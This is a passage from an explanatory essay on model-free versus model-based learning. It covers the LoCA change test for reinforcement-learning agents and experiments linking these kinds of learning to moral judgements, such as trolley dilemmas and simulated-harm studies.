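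Researchers have struggled to show the effect of long training in people. In the best-known experiment, participants spent one day or three pressing keys for M&M's or Fritos, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits through long training, including attempts to repeat that experiment. *The evaluation of devaluation* suggests that apparent habits in this set-up came from flaws in the step meant to make the reward worthless. A person who still wants the snack has good reason to press the key. Before blaming an agent, someone testing it should likewise confirm that the change has taken effect, for instance that the shield has loaded the new model.

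van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted the idea for reinforcement learning. An agent first learns a task with two exits, worth 4 and 2 points. The researchers then lower the first exit's reward to 1 and let the agent train only in a small area around it, which it can't leave except through that exit. Finally they place the agent halfway between the two exits. An agent that planned with a learned model headed for the second exit straight away. Q-learning's failures to do so added up to the equivalent of about 39,500 training steps.

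Having a model isn't enough to pass, though. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three simple methods that all learned a model and did about equally well on the original task. Only one adapted to the change. Of the other two, one recalculated only the value of the state the agent was in, so the change at the exit never affected the values of distant states. The other used a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the agent would still behave as it had before the change. Two larger systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly. DreamerV2 is the predecessor of the world model in Goodall and Belardinelli's shield, so the change test would be worth running on shields of that kind.

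### Pretending to harm someone

Cushman also used the two kinds of learning to explain moral judgement. In one thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people would divert it onto a track where it kills one person, but few would push someone in front of it to stop it. Cushman proposed that people have learned to attach a negative value to acts like pushing because such acts usually end badly, much as a model-free agent does, while their concern for the five workers comes from a model of what will happen. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, proposed a similar account with a third system of fixed, reflex-like responses, and argued that rule-like judgements probably arise from all three together.

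Model-free learning can suit norms about outcomes as well as norms about actions, because Cushman's distinction concerns how a value is stored. The third car stores its −13 as the value of an action, taking the lane, but the number comes from a norm about an outcome. Cushman also notes that in either kind of learning, the reward can be for an action or an outcome.

An experiment by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), works like a change test because it removes the harm from acts that are normally harmful. They divided 108 people into three groups. One group performed five pretend attacks, such as firing a replica handgun into an experimenter's face and smacking a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do the same things. The third made similar movements that didn't suggest harm, such as cutting a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife.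 The experimenter told participants beforehand that the actions were pretend and harmless.

The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels tightened, a sign of stress, before or after three of the five actions. They calculated this from blood pressure and the amount of blood the heart pumps. The table gives the average change from rest.

| Group | Before the action | After the action |
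|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend harm | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend harm | 34 | 10 |
| Performed harmless actions | 29 | −28 |

The people who performed the pretend attacks reacted more strongly than those who watched, which suggests an aversion to the act itself. If people reacted only because they imagined an injured victim, watching should have been about as stressful. But the participants' own reports support this conclusion less well, because both groups felt about equally bad. The physical measurements also exclude 33 people, mostly because of faulty equipment, errors or implausible readings. And pretending to shoot a stranger may be stressful partly because it is embarrassing, unlike cutting a cardboard loaf.

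Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) used questionnaires to test how dislike of acts and dislike of outcomes relate to moral judgement. They asked people how upset they would be by performing harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by witnessing harm, such as a footballer breaking a leg. Dislike of the acts strongly predicted a refusal to sacrifice one person to save several, while dislike of the outcomes was a weak predictor at best.

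Virtual-reality studies have given mixed results. In *Killing for the greater good* (McDonald, Defever and Navarrete, 2017), participants were more aroused when saving five people meant pushing someone than when it meant using a switch, and those who were more aroused were less likely to do harm. However, a test of whether arousal explained the difference between the two situations was not significant. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, people who physically acted out the harm chose it more often than people who only read about it, although an aversion to the movement should have had the opposite effect.

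Ayars (2016), in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, objects that people find many acts unpleasant without thinking them wrong, and that there is little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment make different moral judgements. Ayars also discusses poisoning a drink. Hardly anyone has been punished for putting a substance in a glass, so the negative value would have to belong to a broader action such as "poison a person". But to recognise an act as poisoning, a person has to predict what the substance will do.

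Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave people 13 dilemmas and told them how each of their choices turned out. For one group, breaking a moral rule for the greater good always worked out well, and for the other it always worked out badly. Both groups adjusted their choices. In one of the experiments, participants then imagined harmless versions of harmful acts, such as firing a prop gun, and the two groups' reactions did not differ significantly. Models in which people learn the probabilities of good and bad outcomes were the best fit for about four in five participants in each group. These results count against a purely model-free account of moral learning, but 13 written stories may be too few to change an aversion that people have had since childhood.

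There is some evidence that people rely more on stored action values when others could get hurt. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, had 36 people learn to avoid electric shocks for themselves or a stranger. Each first choice usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other. If a choice led to the less usual place and a shock followed, a model-free learner, which relies on stored action values, would change its first choice. A model-based learner would repeat it, expecting to end up in the other place next time. On a scale from 0 (model-free) to 1 (model-based), participants averaged 0.55 for themselves and 0.45 for the stranger.

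Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, found a different pattern in 92 adults who were earning money. When participants played for someone else, they relied less on both kinds of learning and earned less. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Planning brought no advantage in the task with shocks, but it increased earnings in Huang and colleagues' task, so participants who made less effort for a stranger would have planned less.
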